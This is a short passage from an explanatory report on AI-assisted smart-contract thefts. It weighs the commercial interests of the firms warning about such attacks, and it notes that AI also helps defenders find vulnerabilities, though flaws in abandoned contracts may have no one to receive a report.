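Most of those warning about AI-assisted attacks have a commercial interest in the subject. Chainalysis sells security and tracing services, Immunefi earns money from bug rewards, and ack3, the company behind Gattermayer and colleagues' dataset, offers audits with an AI scan. Anthropic, which worked on SCONE-bench, sells AI models. Anyone can check the thefts on the blockchain, but no one can confirm from the public record that AI caused them, so these interests matter mainly for that claim.

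Cheaper searching also helps defenders. Basis Desk reports that AI helped researchers find 37 critical vulnerabilities in November 2026. Such findings are most useful when a developer is still around to move the money or replace the code. If the contract has been abandoned, researchers may have nobody to report the flaw to, and publishing a warning would also alert thieves.
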